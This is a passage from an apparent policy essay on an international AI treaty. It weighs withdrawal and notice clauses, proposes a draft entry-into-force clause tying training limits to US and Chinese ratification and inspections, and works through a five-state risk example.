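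A short notice period also helps a member that simply wants to race, because the other members have less time to persuade it to stay or prepare for its departure. The scenario leaves out this drawback. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study by Koremenos and Nau that Finke cites. Finke would let members leave only because of extraordinary events, but the departing government would usually decide what counted as extraordinary. The United States used a clause like this to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used one to announce its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

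Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no state outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. An entry-into-force clause that required all states with that chance to join would therefore make it safer to omit one. His proposed agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when members could safely relax the limits. If members couldn't agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A risk of a fixed end date is that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last year preparing to race.

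### A draft clause

A clause that combined several of these devices might read:

1. The duties to report chips and training runs begin when two states have ratified. They bind each later member from the day it ratifies.
2. The limits on training begin when the United States and China have both ratified and inspectors have checked the sites that each has declared.
3. If the limits have not begun 12 months after the treaty opens for signature, the states that have ratified shall meet. Each may choose to accept the limits without the missing state.
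4. A member whose chips exceed the amount in Annex A shall admit permanent inspectors within 60 days.
5. If the United States or China withdraws, the limits end for the other members on the same day, except for those that choose to keep them. Reporting and inspections continue.

Under the fifth paragraph, part of the entry condition must continue to be met after the treaty enters into force. Under the usual rule, if either the United States or China left, the limits would still bind the other, and either government might refuse to ratify for that reason.

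In the five-state example, with A and B as the two named states, the limits could take effect without C, leaving a 5% risk, or without E, leaving 1%. If B refused, A could decide after a year to go ahead with the other three, leaving a 15% risk. If A refused, the other four could reduce the risk to 20% at best, and each would have to decide whether that was worth giving up its own projects.
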